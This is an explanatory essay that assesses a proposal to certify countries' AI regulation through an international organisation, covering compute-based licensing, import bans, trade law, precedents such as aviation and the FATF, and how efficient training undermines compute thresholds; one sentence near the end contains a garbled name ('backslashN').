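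Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose certifying countries to deal with that difficulty. Governments would set up an International AI Organization to judge whether a country had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them. Participating countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries.

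As an example, the researchers suggest that each certified country could require three kinds of licence: one for developing and deploying models above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, one for the firms that train them, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would not be allowed to rent computing power to unlicensed firms or projects. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf.

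The arrangement is modelled on aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that fails. American officials do not need to inspect every foreign aircraft, because the foreign regulator is supposed to have done so. A similar arrangement for AI would give the Malaysian government a reason to inspect data centres in Malaysia, which neither the EU nor California can do.

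The import ban is the weakest part. A washing machine designed with the help of an uncertified model looks like any other washing machine, whereas an aircraft shows up on radar and has a known operator. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up on a simpler version of this problem that involved only one family of solvents. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt. A ban limited to AI models and online services would be more realistic, although people could still copy weights privately.

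The politics are also difficult. The leading powers broadly agreed on what they wanted from aviation safety and limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI differ more. Some might use international inspections to learn a rival's technical secrets. The proposal reduces that risk by leaving inspections to national regulators, though the organisation might still need to know about the newest training methods to write good standards. If certification required each country to enforce the import ban, others could leave once one large market did.

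Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. The researchers argue that WTO rules would allow restrictions that protect life and health if they passed a necessity test. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributed to it, how far it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Preventing catastrophic accidents is easy to defend as an important aim, but it would be harder to show that a ban contributed much to it if customs officers could not recognise the banned goods.

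Trager and colleagues find the record of similar schemes encouraging. The Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' controls on money laundering, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues add that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. Countries can adopt the right laws without catching many more criminals, and they could likewise adopt AI rules that have little effect.

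More recent work gives mixed support. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, which might provide a basis for common standards. But they differ in almost everything else, and only the EU and South Korea combine a definition of the models they cover with a numerical trigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that coordination can prevent firms from moving to escape strict rules, but also limits national sovereignty and leaves less room for experiments in regulation.

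Efficient training could be the most serious problem for the scheme. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100 chips would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations, so the two illustrative thresholds fit together reasonably well. But if developers can build dangerous models with much less compute, they can train them in data centres too small to need a licence. Anthropic's disclosure led backslashN to fear that unmonitored computing clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they cannot already. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the compute threshold as algorithms improved, but each reduction would mean more firms and data centres to inspect.
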